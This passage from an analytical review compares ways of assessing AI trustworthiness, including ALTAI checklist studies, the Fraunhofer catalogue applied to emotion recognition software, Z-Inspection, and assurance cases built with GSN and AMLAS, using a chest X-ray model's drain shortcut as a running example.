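In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud (2026) compared independent assessments of a single system to find out whether ALTAI is usable for AI that a company has bought rather than developed. The system recommends products on a Norwegian website for buying and selling used goods, based on a user's browsing, past purchases and demographic characteristics.

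The study proceeded as follows:

1. The researchers mapped the steps a buyer takes on the website, and used the map to narrow the assessment from the whole platform to the recommender.
2. They studied ALTAI together. Each then tried out the section on human agency alone and noted unclear questions, and they used these notes to agree on how to read the list.
3. Each researcher completed the full assessment independently. One specialised in human-computer interaction, one in AI and one in data protection.
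4. Two employees of the company, a senior manager and a senior technical specialist, jointly completed a fourth assessment.

The table gives some of the scores. They are approximate because the article shows them mainly in a chart and describes some only in words.

| Assessor | Transparency | Fairness | Societal and environmental well-being | Technical robustness and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
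| Analyst 1 | 0 | 0 | Low to middling | Low |
| Analyst 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Analyst 3 | 3 | Below 1 | 3.5 to 4 | Low |
| Company | 4 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 1 to 1.5 |

If the chart uses the same scale as the self-ratings, the assessors rated the recommender's transparency anywhere from "non-existing" to "fully adequate". Their ratings of fairness and societal well-being also differed widely. The requirement that seems to need attention first varies across the four charts, so someone who saw only Analyst 1's chart would probably start with transparency, while someone who saw only the company's would leave it alone.

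These differences remained after the researchers had studied the list together and practised on one section. Organisations that use ALTAI without such preparation might disagree even more. Tokas and colleagues describe the inter-rater reliability as low, based on a comparison of the charts. They did not calculate a reliability statistic, which would have meant little with four assessments of one system.

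All four assessors gave robustness a low score, but their agreement does not confirm that the recommender is weak in this area. None of the three researchers had seen any security test results, and people who lack the same document may give the same low score whether or not the system is robust.

### Why the assessors disagreed

Tokas and colleagues had no complete description of the recommender's architecture and no documentation of its model or training data. They also lacked performance evaluations, bias analyses and detailed records of how the company governed the system. The company could not fill all these gaps because it had bought the component from a supplier and its senior staff could not answer several questions about how it worked. The researchers did not ask the supplier for the missing documents because they wanted to reproduce the conditions that companies usually face.

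ALTAI has no "don't know" answer, so the assessors had to guess when they lacked information. Two people who knew equally little about the system could produce different scores, because one might record a missing bias analysis as a "no" while another might assume that the supplier had done one. The chart does not distinguish guesses from findings, so Tokas and colleagues could not tell whether Analyst 1's low scores reflected a poor opinion of the system or uncertainty about it.

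The researchers also found several questions too general to interpret with confidence. The list doesn't distinguish between software developers and product owners, who know different things. Many questions assume that the organisation built the AI itself. One recommendation was to provide a "stop button", which makes sense for a robot but is hard to apply to suggestions in an online shop.

Finally, assessors disagree because they weigh values differently. With enough documentation, an assessor can check whether a system resists attack, but two assessors with identical documents can still disagree about what is fair or good for society. Tokas and colleagues therefore expect better documentation to reduce the variation but not eliminate it. Their study could not determine how much missing information, unclear questions and different values each contributed.

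A study could separate the possible causes of disagreement by giving several assessors the same complete file on one system, letting them answer "don't know", and asking them to record the reason for each answer. If the researchers also planted a fault in the system, they could count how many assessors found it. Tokas and colleagues had no such reference point and make no claim about how trustworthy the recommender is, so their results show that the assessors disagreed but not which of them was closest to the truth.

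The case also differs from those the AI Act regulates most strictly, because a recommender for second-hand goods is not a high-risk system. Tokas and colleagues rate the reliability of their findings as low for fields such as health and energy. They were also assessors in their own study. A manufacturer of X-ray software has its own technical file and would have to guess less often than they did. A hospital that buys the software is in a similar position to the company in Norway, because it depends on what the supplier chooses to disclose.

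### What other users found, and whether anyone checked

Most other published uses of ALTAI involve one assessment per system, so they provide little evidence of whether assessors agree, but they do give some idea of which issues the list reveals.

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, Borg, Bronson and colleagues (2021) applied ALTAI to SMIRK, a research prototype that automatically brakes a car when it detects a pedestrian. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two others revised them with a focus on ethics, and the remaining four, from an engineering company, reviewed the result. The team dismissed many questions as not applicable, including the entire section on society and the environment, which it considered too broad for a supplier of driver assistance.

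In answering the remaining questions, the team suggested a dashboard light to show whether the car is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is designed to work. The driver needs to know this to avoid relying on the system too much. The team also noted that a connected car can use the driver's braking to identify pedestrians it missed, but that unnecessary braking by the car would go unrecorded unless the driver could report it.

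Borg and colleagues did not test these ideas in the study. They answered for a fictional supplier, "Company X", so many of the answers describe good intentions. They answered, for example, that Company X holds a privacy certificate and trains all its staff in fairness. The team had identified the system's main hazard, braking when nobody is there, in a separate risk workshop.

The group intended the 2020 revision to remove overlaps, but Borg and colleagues found that most of the accountability section repeated material from the sections on robustness and transparency. They wanted separate versions of the list for different stages of development, and examples for each industry.

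Rajamäki and colleagues studied three projects testing technology for people over 60. The first used a smart mirror and sensors to detect falls, among other things, the second guided physical rehabilitation at home, and the third monitored people's health remotely through phones and wearable devices. One leader from each project completed ALTAI for the team. All three received advice to reduce the environmental impact of their systems, and at least two received advice on bias in data and on consulting affected communities.

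The project partners called ALTAI reliable and easy to use, but no project had a second assessor, so their view of its reliability is only an impression. The researchers discussed the recommendations with the partners in workshops, which can show whether the advice is useful but not whether a fall detector misses falls. The researchers also found the advice "extensive, repeated, and difficult to understand and use", and wrote a shorter list of their own.

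Fedele, Punzi and Tramacere (2024, *The ALTAI checklist as a tool to assess ethical and legal implications*) used the list on a prototype they had developed to predict which students are at risk of failing. They warn that the data it needs could expose vulnerable children to privacy breaches, and that its predictions could discriminate by gender, ethnicity or social background. They conclude that the list draws attention to weaknesses developers commonly overlook. This was a first-party assessment of a demonstration system, and the risks they name were already familiar from the literature on AI in schools. An outside assessor might have looked for problems more specific to this model, such as a group of students whose failures it rarely predicts.

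Developers may respond to a low score with only a small change. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, software that estimates a person's age from dental X-rays. Its lowest ALTAI scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. The developers responded to the first by adding a disclaimer that affirms their respect for human autonomy, which may make users more cautious but does not change the model's estimates. They decided that the five requirements with higher scores needed no further changes.

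A self-assessment can miss a faulty system because its developer decides that it is out of scope. In 2021 the Human Brain Project, a large European research programme, sent its researchers a questionnaire adapted from ALTAI. Of the 115 people whose responses were analysed, 40 said they worked with AI, and only 14 said their system was significant enough to need the detailed questions. The questionnaire ended early for the other 101. Rajamäki and colleagues, who discuss this survey, note that the researchers were unsure whether the definitions covered their work.

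Four of the 14 said that their training data might be biased or lack diversity. One respondent said that the bias came from the regions where the data originated and that it raised no issue of discrimination. That may be correct, but the survey could not test it. The question prompted the researcher to identify and record a bias, as intended, but the same researcher then decided that it did not matter.

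### Do the scores mislead?

Radclyffe and colleagues broadly favour ALTAI. They praise it for moving the debate from principles to procedures, for its breadth, and for giving organisations a place to start. They also count it as a strength that the guidelines could become "an objective tool that can measure the results". The Norwegian study is evidence against this last claim. Assessors who use an objective tool to measure the same thing should get similar scores, but the transparency scores in that study ranged from 0 to about 4.

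Even if assessors agreed, a score would be hard to interpret. Radclyffe and colleagues point out that the tool takes no account of risk, so software that allocates aeroplane seats faces the same standard as software that helps fly the aeroplane. The tool also holds a start-up running its first experiment to the same standard as a large technology company. Radclyffe and colleagues would like organisations to be able to compare themselves with their peers, as they can with credit ratings, but such comparisons would mean little if scores depended on who filled in the form.

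They also worry about organisations assessing themselves, and recommend independent audits. The problem extends beyond ALTAI. In *Ethical AI Governance*, a review of evaluation methods, McCormack and Bendechache find that trustworthy AI assessment relies primarily on self-assessment.

High scores could also serve as an excuse. Radclyffe and colleagues suggest that if a system fails after scoring well, its maker can reply that "we did everything reasonably expected of us". They see this as a way to protect trust in the industry, provided the list keeps improving. The maker of the X-ray system could say the same after its software had missed untreated patients for years. It would have answered every question sincerely, but its high score would be based on the same incomplete testing that failed to detect the fault.

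Defenders can reply that this criticism mistakes ALTAI's purpose, since the expert group describes it as an aid to reflection and disclaims any guarantee. Tokas and colleagues saw how far the scores diverged but still recommend the list as a framework for discussion. They found that it gave them a shared understanding of the requirements and raised concerns about the recommender. Disagreement can also be useful, because it shows a team where information is missing or a question is ambiguous.

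This reply is right about the purpose of the list, but it does not fully answer the objection. The tool still scores each requirement, and people publish those scores and act on them, as the developers of AgeX did when they left five requirements alone. If the designers want a discussion, they could remove the scores, or at least link each recommendation to the answers behind it and let users state how confident they are, as Tokas and colleagues propose.

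The evidence that the discussion helps is also weak. It consists mainly of participants' impressions, which differ. The Norwegian company called the method thorough but answered "Very little useful" when asked how useful the exercise had been for evaluating the recommender's quality. None of the studies described here compared a team that had the list with one that spent the same number of hours discussing its system without it. ALTAI may well help people find faults, but these studies can't show by how much.

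One possible improvement is to ask about facts instead of opinions. ETAPAS, a European project led by Italy's finance ministry, developed a rival method for the public sector. In a policy brief comparing that method with ALTAI, the project argues that self-assessment questions are not very objective. But many of ETAPAS's own questions ask whether an organisation has put a procedure in place, and the X-ray company could answer yes to those too.

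Its other idea, taking some indicators directly from the system's operating data, is more promising for faults of this kind. One such indicator is a count of collisions between a rehabilitation robot and the people around it. The equivalent for X-ray software would be the share of collapsed lungs it detects in patients without a drain. Somebody would still have to choose that indicator and label the images. Expert-led procedures built on the same ethical guidelines are meant to supply the knowledge needed for this from outside.

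A team using the current ALTAI can get more from the list if its members answer separately before they meet. Suppose four people at the X-ray company rate how well it has tested for problematic cases. The developer, the data scientist and the compliance officer each give a 4, and the radiologist gives a 1. The average is 3.25, which is better than "adequate", so a chart based on it would raise no concern. Only the radiologist's 1 points to the drain fault, and the company will find the fault only if somebody asks why the radiologist rated the testing so low.

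## What do structured assessments by experts add?

In a structured assessment, assessors start from the risks of one particular system, derive criteria from them and require evidence that the system meets each one. Users of a checklist such as ALTAI all answer much the same questions and can answer yes without giving evidence. The extra work can expose faults that someone sincerely answering yes would miss, as it did in a 2026 study of software that recognises emotions from faces. But assessors rarely find faults they haven't thought to look for, and the researchers in that study passed a system that performed badly on people over 70.

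### How a risk becomes a criterion

The argument for starting from risks is that the right requirement depends on how the system is used. Schmitz, Akila and colleagues (2022) point out in *The why and how of trustworthy AI* that fairness is irrelevant to AI in a production plant but matters a great deal in credit scoring. By then, researchers had proposed more than 20 measures of fairness, but no official body had said which to use for a given purpose or what value was acceptable. Someone therefore has to work out the requirement for each system.

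One structured approach has two phases, illustrated here with credit scoring. In the first, the assessor starts from the risk and works towards a way to measure it. Loans affect people's finances, so fairness is relevant, and anti-discrimination law helps to identify the groups that might lose out. The assessor then chooses a measure, such as statistical parity, which compares how often each group gets a favourable decision. In the second phase, the assessor uses evidence to show what the lender did to reduce the risk and whether the system meets the target.

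Suppose a lender allows approval rates for men and women to differ by at most 5 percentage points. If its software approves 600 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women, the rates differ by 15 points and the system fails. The same lender could truthfully answer in ALTAI that it tests for bias, even though its system failed the test.

### The Fraunhofer catalogue, step by step

The most detailed public procedure of this kind is the AI Assessment Catalogue from Fraunhofer IAIS, a German research institute. It appeared in German in 2021 and in English as *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023). Developers can use it to document their own system, and outside assessors can use it to examine someone else's. It has six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. An assessment proceeds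 as follows:

1. **Describe the system.** The description covers its task, inputs, outputs and setting, and the settings in which nobody should use it.
2. **Estimate the possible damage in each dimension as low, medium or high.** Dimensions with a low rating drop out. Reliability can never be low, because if errors didn't matter, random outputs would do just as well.
3. **Analyse the risks and set objectives.** Each remaining dimension splits into risk areas. Reliability, for example, has separate areas for ordinary inputs, corrupted inputs, inputs the system was never meant to handle, estimates of uncertainty, and changes over time. The objectives state how much residual risk is acceptable.
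4. **Turn the objectives into criteria.** Where possible, a criterion consists of a measure and a target range, and the assessor must justify both.
5. **Document the measures taken.** These can concern the data, the AI component, the ordinary software around it, or its operation. Depending on the measure, the evidence is documentation, a test report that describes the test data, or a description of a process.
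6. **Judge each risk area and then each dimension.** The assessor records every criterion that the system does not fully meet.
7. **Weigh the dimensions against each other.** Greater transparency can help attackers, for instance, and some kinds of fairness can reduce accuracy.

Under the last step, an unmet criterion may be acceptable if the gap is within reasonable limits and the assessor can plausibly show that such a trade-off makes it unavoidable.

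Steps 3 and 4 largely determine what the assessment can find. Poretschkin and colleagues warn that their list of risks is not exhaustive and that assessors must look for others. Like the AI Act, the catalogue sets no thresholds, so a company assessing itself can still choose a convenient target. However, it must write down its reasons, which a reviewer can challenge. Schmitz and colleagues, several of whom also wrote the catalogue, acknowledge a gap between what testing tools measure and what would justify calling a risk controlled. They suggest writing more detailed criteria for classes of similar uses.

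An assessor can also apply the catalogue using the documentation alone, by judging whether it is plausible, complete and appropriate. According to Poretschkin and colleagues, an assessment gives more assurance if the assessor runs independent tests.

### A trial on emotion recognition

RIOT is an art installation in which a film changes according to the viewer's emotions. A webcam records the viewer's face, and the open-source software EmoPy classifies the expression. The AI Act treats emotion recognition as high-risk, although a mistake in this setting would do little harm.

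In *Practical Application and Limitations of AI Certification Catalogues*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2025) first applied the Fraunhofer catalogue to the software's existing documentation. They had built neither the catalogue nor the software. They rated four dimensions as medium risk and examined two of them, reliability and fairness. The software failed on fairness because its developers had not defined which groups to compare or how. On reliability, they judged that the software performed well enough but needed better documentation and robustness tests. They found the catalogue thorough but slow to use, partly because some questions were nearly identical. They also found that it gave little guidance on how to answer its questions.

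The original developers had moved on, so nobody could repair the faults. For their second study, *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026), the researchers rebuilt the software, tested it, improved it and assessed it again on the same two dimensions. They found three main deficiencies in the rebuilt version:

- **Its confidence was very low.** It chose the right emotion out of four about 54% of the time, but its average confidence in its answers was only 27%. If it had rated all four emotions as equally likely, the figure would have been 25%.
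- **The data had no demographic labels.** Nobody could compare accuracy between groups. When the researchers used another AI tool to estimate each person's race, gender and age, they found that the faces were mostly white and middle-aged.
- **The training images did not prepare it for head coverings.** The developers had altered images to add variety, but none of the alterations imitated a headscarf or a cap.

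The researchers checked the first finding with entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probabilities over the possible answers. Four equally likely answers give an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. The model's entropy was 1.38, so it was barely distinguishing between the emotions, which the accuracy figure did not show.

To fix these problems, the researchers added a third collection of images, labelled every image with estimated demographics, and created variants with poor light, blur and simulated headwear. They also built a larger network and trained it to give more weight to rarer emotions.

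| | Rebuilt original | Improved version |
|---|---|---|
| Original images in the dataset | 20,940 | 23,630 |
| Adjustable parameters in the network | About 1,700 | Over 300,000 |
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 68.2% |
| Average confidence | 27% | 78.7% |
| Entropy | 1.38 | 0.53 |

The improvement may be smaller than it looks, because the two accuracy figures come from different sets of images and the second set may have been easier. Higher confidence is also good only if accuracy matches it. A model that is 79% confident on average should be right about 79% of the time, but this one was right 68% of the time. If the 79% and 68% figures cover the same images, the researchers replaced an underconfident model with an overconfident one.

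It is also uncertain whether the original software had the confidence problem. The 2025 paper reports about 15,640 parameters for the original network, roughly nine times as many as in the rebuilt one, so the fault may have arisen in the rebuilding. The study still shows that testing can reveal a fault that isn't visible in an accuracy figure, but it doesn't prove that the earlier document review missed one.

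### A fault found and then accepted

With labels in place, the researchers could measure the improved system's accuracy by group.

| Group | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Women | 69.8% |
| Men | 66.2% |
| Caucasian | Nearly 70% |
| Asian | 67% |
| African-American | 62% |
| Age 0 to 69 | Over 68% |
| Age 70 and over | 45.6% |

Autischer and colleagues did not fix the last gap because they could not find more training images of older people, who are not the installation's main audience. They said the gap would have to be closed before anyone certified the system for other settings. They still concluded that the differences between groups were acceptable and that the system met the catalogue's fairness and reliability requirements.

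This conclusion is hard to defend. The researchers required an accuracy of at least 60% but applied this threshold only to the overall figure, and accuracy for people over 70 is well below it. The catalogue allows gaps that trade-offs between dimensions make unavoidable, but a shortage of images is not such a trade-off. The intended audience is a better argument, but then the assessment should limit its conclusion to people under 70. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the result for people over 70, which allows readers to challenge the conclusion.

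The assessment also left much of the AI Act uncovered. For lack of time, the researchers skipped four of the six dimensions, including two they had rated as medium risk. A provider would still have to meet the Act's other requirements, such as setting up a quality management system and completing the formal conformity assessment. The provider would first have to check that the use is legal, because the Act has banned emotion recognition in workplaces and education since February 2025, except for medical or safety purposes.

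A commercial version could not rely on self-certification either, because biometric systems like this one need a notified body while the harmonised standards are unfinished. The researchers acknowledge that the Fraunhofer catalogue is not a harmonised standard, but recommend it as preparation.

### Z-Inspection and scenarios of use

Z-Inspection, which Zicari and colleagues introduced in 2021, relies more on discussion. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026) divides it into three phases. The participants agree on the framework for the assessment ("set up"), identify ethical, technical and legal issues ("assess"), then address these issues and make recommendations ("resolve"). According to *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024), an interdisciplinary team examines claims about the system and the evidence for them, then links each issue to ethical principles such as the seven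 EU requirements.

The team works from scenarios of use. *Co-design for Trustworthy AI* (2026) applies the method to a tool for predicting diabetes from genetic data. According to the paper, a scenario describes the aim of the system, the people involved and what they expect, the process in which they use the system, and the technology.

Scenarios are a promising way to find the drain fault. A scenario for the X-ray software might begin with a patient arriving with chest pain. A radiographer takes an image, the software raises an alarm, and a doctor inserts a drain. Seeing these events in order, someone may notice that the doctor inserts the drain after the software analyses the image, and ask why so many of the training images already show one.

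The method takes many people's time. *To explain or not to explain?* describes an assessment of a clinical decision support system (software that advises medical staff). The assessment took four online workshops, with 23, 29, 23 and 8 participants from medicine, computer science and the social sciences, including the people who had initiated the system. They discussed how the system worked, the evidence for it, and its technical, ethical and legal implications. The paper uses the case to examine what role explanations should play in such software, and does not count the system's faults.

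Claims about Z-Inspection's results in healthcare are mostly general. *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025) cites earlier research in which the method helped identify ethical risks, improved the design of systems and increased stakeholders' trust. The first two outcomes are useful, but they do not show what proportion of risks the method detects. Increased trust is weaker evidence, because people also trust a system more after an assessment that overlooked its faults.

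### Linking the law to tests

Two other groups have tried to translate legal requirements into specific checks. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) sorts the Act's obligations under 11 headings, divides them into 48 narrower requirements and lists 66 ways to verify them. It distinguishes controls, which examine processes, documents and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves.

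The framework's tables contain 53 controls and only 13 tests. Several of the tests check whether someone else has done the testing, for example whether developers have examined the data for gaps in representation. A framework like this makes it harder to forget a topic, but a company could satisfy most of it without measuring anything new.

Buscemi and colleagues illustrate the framework with a system that the Swedish vehicle manufacturer Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network. Some entries describe completed work, such as trials with simulated attacks. Others are instructions, including one to provide the detection rate, which they don't report. They present the case as a partial illustration and report no faults. The case shows how a company could organise its evidence, but not whether the framework finds problems.

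The second group, Forster, Schilling and colleagues, worked with CertX, a Swiss certification company. *AI Assessment in Practice*, their paper in the Dagstuhl proceedings, presents an assessment scheme that draws on 38 standards, laws and guidance documents. The scheme has 139 objectives and 260 "means of compliance", which are the processes, documents or technical methods that satisfy an objective. For instance, one objective is to define performance metrics, and one of its means of compliance is to justify the choice of metrics.

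Forster and colleagues put more emphasis on measurement. They evaluated 95 technical methods and built software that automatically repeats the tests whenever developers change the model's code or data. This could catch a fault that returns after a repair, provided a test for it already exists. The scheme did not yet cover fairness or data privacy. They tried it on software that classifies skin lesions and software that detects vehicles on construction sites. They believe both cases demonstrate its effectiveness, but they name no fault in either system.

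capAI, which researchers at Oxford published in 2022, is a procedure for conformity assessment under what was then the draft AI Act. An organisation follows an internal review protocol from the design of a system to its retirement, and can publish a scorecard for customers. As with the other schemes, its design alone cannot show how many faults it would catch.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure and case | Evidence required | Effort | Faults reported | Independently confirmed? |
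|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraunhofer catalogue: emotion recognition | Documents, test reports and process descriptions for each criterion | Slow; time allowed only two of six dimensions | Low confidence, missing labels, unbalanced data, poor accuracy over 70 | No, but the code is public |
| Z-Inspection: clinical decision support | Evidence for claims about the system, examined through scenarios | Four workshops of 8 to 29 people | Ethical and technical issues, with no count of faults | Unclear; the system's initiators took part |
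| 2025 verification framework: vehicle cyberattacks | Results of controls and tests | 66 activities, partly applied | None | Nothing to confirm |
| Dagstuhl scheme: skin lesions and construction vehicles | Processes, documents and results of technical methods | 260 means of compliance, with some tests automated | None named | Nothing to confirm |

The emotion recognition study provides the clearest evidence because it reports specific faults and the measurements behind them. The last two rows list no faults, but this is hard to interpret. The systems may have been sound, the procedures may have missed something, or the researchers may have been more interested in explaining their method than in listing a partner's mistakes.

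### The step that would expose the drain fault

In the Fraunhofer catalogue, the drain fault belongs under reliability on ordinary inputs, because untreated patients are the kind of case the software is for. Whether the assessor finds it depends on how specific the risk analysis is. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the results in the table, but the threshold of 0.85 is invented.

| Step | Nobody thinks of drains | Someone thinks of drains |
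|---|---|---|
| Risk | The software misses collapsed lungs | The software misses collapsed lungs in untreated patients |
| Criterion | AUC of at least 0.85 for all patients | AUC of at least 0.85 for patients without a drain |
| Test | Score all the images together | Label the drains and score each group separately |
| Result | 0.87: criterion met | 0.77: criterion not met |

Both assessors follow the procedure correctly and produce a genuine test report. The second assessor finds the fault because someone on the team knows how doctors treat a collapsed lung.

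The catalogue's fairness section would probably not lead assessors to consider chest drains. It asks them to identify groups that might be at a disadvantage, suggests ethnic origin, gender, religion, disability, age and sexual identity, and tells them to add other groups where the use calls for it. But the instructions refer to sensitive characteristics present in the data. A chest drain is not a sensitive characteristic, and many datasets do not record it. The emotion recognition researchers faced a similar lack of labels and estimated them, but they knew to estimate age because it is a standard item on lists of this kind.

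Some methods can find a shortcut that nobody suspects. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the Dagstuhl scheme, recommends searching systematically for weaknesses, including with techniques that explain a model's output. One such technique highlights the parts of an image that influenced the result. A radiologist would probably notice if the highlights kept falling on the drain, but an engineer might mistake the drain for part of the disease.

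Testing a model at other hospitals can also expose shortcuts, but it works better for some than for others. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* describes a study by Zech and colleagues of 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions, in which a pneumonia model achieved good results by relying on spurious correlations. A test at a new hospital can expose a model that has learned the peculiarities of the hospital where it was trained. It could easily miss the drain shortcut, because the new hospital's images would also show drains.

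### Who publishes the cases

Most of the published evidence comes from people with a stake in the methods. Fraunhofer's *Use Cases for Trustworthy AI* says its own catalogue has been tested "with successful results in numerous pilot projects". Zicari, who introduced Z-Inspection, co-wrote *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023), which draws on the method's use in healthcare and environmental monitoring. Buscemi and colleagues and Forster and colleagues also report on schemes they designed.

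The emotion recognition studies are a partial exception, because the researchers did not write the catalogue. But in the second study, they assessed software they had rebuilt and improved. Two of the three researchers also work for Know Center, an Austrian research company that awards its own seal for trustworthy AI under its *Trustworthy AI Assessment Guideline* (2026). They still published unflattering results, including the failure on fairness in 2025.

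This selection could distort the evidence in either direction. People who design a method know it better than an ordinary assessor would, can choose a system that suits it, and may not publish a case in which it found nothing. That would make the method look more effective than it is. But a company that lends its system to researchers may not want the worst faults published, so a method may have found more than its designers can report. Published cases therefore don't support even a rough estimate of a detection rate.

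The emotion recognition software could help to measure how many faults different assessment procedures find, because the rebuilt original is public and the researchers have documented several of its faults. Independent teams that had not read the study could each assess the rebuilt original with a different procedure, and someone could then count the known faults each team found. The improved version would be a useful second test of how many teams notice its low accuracy for people over 70, and how many of those teams would still pass it.

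## How does an assurance case argue that an AI system is trustworthy?

An engineer writes an assurance case by starting with a broad claim about a system, such as "this X-ray software is acceptably safe in an emergency department", and dividing it into narrower claims until a test result or another document can support each one. Engineers call a case about safety a safety case.

Every assurance case has claims, evidence, and an argument that connects them. For the X-ray software, the claim is that it works on emergency patients, and a good test score is evidence. The argument has to explain why the software's score on stored images is a guide to how it will perform on those patients. Checklists and test reports usually leave out this step, which is where the drain fault lies.

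### From nuclear reactors to diagrams of arguments

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases for their designs after the Windscale reactor accident of 1957, and a 1965 law made such cases compulsory. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) describes the early ones as narratives about a design and the reasons for it.

In 1972, a government committee under Lord Robens recommended that safety law should set goals and leave the methods to the companies that create the risks. The offshore oil industry still worked under older rules in 1988, when an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. The public inquiry recommended safety cases, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75%. This decline is encouraging but weak evidence for safety cases, because the whole system of regulation changed at the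 same time.

In the late 1970s, Britain was considering an American reactor design in which computers helped to shut the reactor down. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into a narrative, so they required an explicit argument for how the evidence showed that the design met its safety goals. For years, most writers buried this argument in long prose. Rushby quotes three researchers who reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the reasoning.

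Some of those who tried to fix this drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of everyday argument, published in the 1950s. In this model, a person supports a claim with facts and with a warrant, the general reason why such facts support such a claim. The model also includes rebuttals, the circumstances in which the claim would fail. In the X-ray example, the fact is the test score, and the warrant is that performance on test images predicts performance on patients. One rebuttal would be that the patients in the test images differ from those the system will be used on.

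Two notations for drawing these arguments emerged in the 1990s. The University of York developed the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), and the British consultancy Adelard developed Claims-Argument-Evidence. Rushby considers them similar, but finds that Adelard's notation places more emphasis on the written justification of each step, while York's places more on the overall structure.

### The parts of the Goal Structuring Notation

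A GSN diagram is a tree with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom. *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) describes how a writer works down from the top claim through a strategy to smaller claims, and then to the evidence.

| Element | What it holds | Example for the X-ray software |
|---|---|---|
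| Goal | A claim, which must be true or false | The model is accurate enough for emergency patients |
| Strategy | The way the writer divides a goal into smaller goals | Consider the model first and the doctors second |
| Solution | A reference to a piece of evidence | The test report |
| Context | Information that fixes what a goal means | Adults arriving at an emergency department |
| Assumption | Something the writer takes to be true | The test images are representative |
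| Justification | The reason for a choice | Why specialists accept an AUC of 0.85 |

The completed tree is rarely a proof, because most steps are inductive, so the smaller claims make the larger one likely but don't guarantee it. In a deductive step, the larger claim must be true if the smaller ones are.

### A small case for the chest X-ray software

The case below is invented, except for the AUC of 0.87, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured on a real model.

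- **Goal 1:** The software is acceptably safe for alerting doctors to collapsed lungs.
  - **Context:** The patients are adults arriving at an emergency department. A doctor reads every image.
  - **Strategy:** Show that the model is accurate enough, that doctors catch most of its remaining mistakes, and that the hospital runs the version the maker tested.
    - **Goal 2:** The model is accurate enough for these patients.
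      - **Justification:** A panel of radiologists judged an AUC of at least 0.85 to be acceptable.
      - **Assumption: The test images are representative of these patients. (This hides the drain fault.)**
      - **Goal 2.1:** The model has an AUC of at least 0.85 on the test images.
        - **Evidence:** Test report, AUC 0.87.
    - **Goal 3:** Doctors catch most of the model's remaining mistakes.
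      - **Evidence:** A trial in which doctors read images with the software's help.
    - **Goal 4:** The hospital runs the version that the maker tested.
      - **Evidence:** The installation record.

The test report is genuine and supports Goal 2.1, but Goal 2 doesn't follow, because newly arrived patients rarely have the chest drains that are common in the test images. The diagram gives the assumption its own line, which makes it easier to challenge than a sentence in the middle of a long report. But GSN doesn't require the writer to support an assumption with evidence, and a careless writer could leave it out.

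A reviewer who distrusts the assumption can ask the maker to replace it with two further goals.

- **Goal 2.2:** The test images resemble emergency patients in the treatment they have already received.
  - **Evidence:** A count of drains. Of the collapsed lungs, 80% have one, so the goal is false.
- **Goal 2.3:** The model has an AUC of at least 0.85 on patients without a drain.
  - **Evidence:** A separate test, AUC 0.77. The model does not meet the goal.

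The maker then has to retrain the model or withdraw the claim about emergency patients.

### AMLAS, a method for learned components

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, by Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) at the University of York, provides a standard set of claims that a team can use in an assurance case for a machine-learning model. The method has six stages, each with tasks, documents to produce and a GSN pattern for the team to fill in.

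| Stage | What the team does | What could expose the drain fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Works out which of the whole system's safety requirements depend on the model | A description of when in their care patients have the X-ray |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turns these into measurable targets for performance and robustness | A separate target for untreated patients |
| 3. Data | Sets requirements for the data's relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance, then checks them | A count of drains |
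| 4. Learning | Trains candidate models, tests them and records the reasons for each choice | A review of the collapsed lungs that the model missed |
| 5. Verification | Has people independent of the developers test the chosen model on data the developers have not seen | A separate score for untreated patients |
| 6. Deployment | Tests the model inside the whole system and plans for its errors | A test that follows a patient from arrival to treatment |

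A team that finds a problem at one stage goes back to an earlier one. For example, if the model fails in bright sunlight, the team may have to collect more images taken in those conditions.

The guidance is good at prompting questions, but the answers depend on what the team knows. One example of a data requirement is that X-ray images for British hospitals should come from the types of machine those hospitals use. This is sensible, but the maker could meet it with images in which nearly every collapsed lung has a drain. Hawkins and colleagues also describe a model for predicting acute kidney failure whose training data came overwhelmingly from men (93.6%), and say its developers should have required balance between the sexes. The X-ray team would need a similar requirement for balance between treated and untreated patients. It may be most likely to notice this by following the advice to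 base tests of medical systems on clinical pathways, the sequence of steps in a patient's care.

AMLAS covers only the learned component. Its first pattern includes the explicit assumption that engineers have correctly worked out the model's safety requirements, and the argument for that assumption belongs in the case for the whole system. The method focuses on models trained on labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to models that learn by trial and error, using a simulated vehicle that must reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

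### The published case for SMIRK

Companies seldom publish their safety cases, so outsiders have few complete examples to examine. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues released one for SMIRK, the pedestrian-braking prototype on which some of them had tried ALTAI. They believe it is the first complete use of AMLAS by people who did not invent the method, although the inventors gave them a workshop.

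SMIRK works in four steps:

1. A radar detects an object that the car will hit within four seconds.
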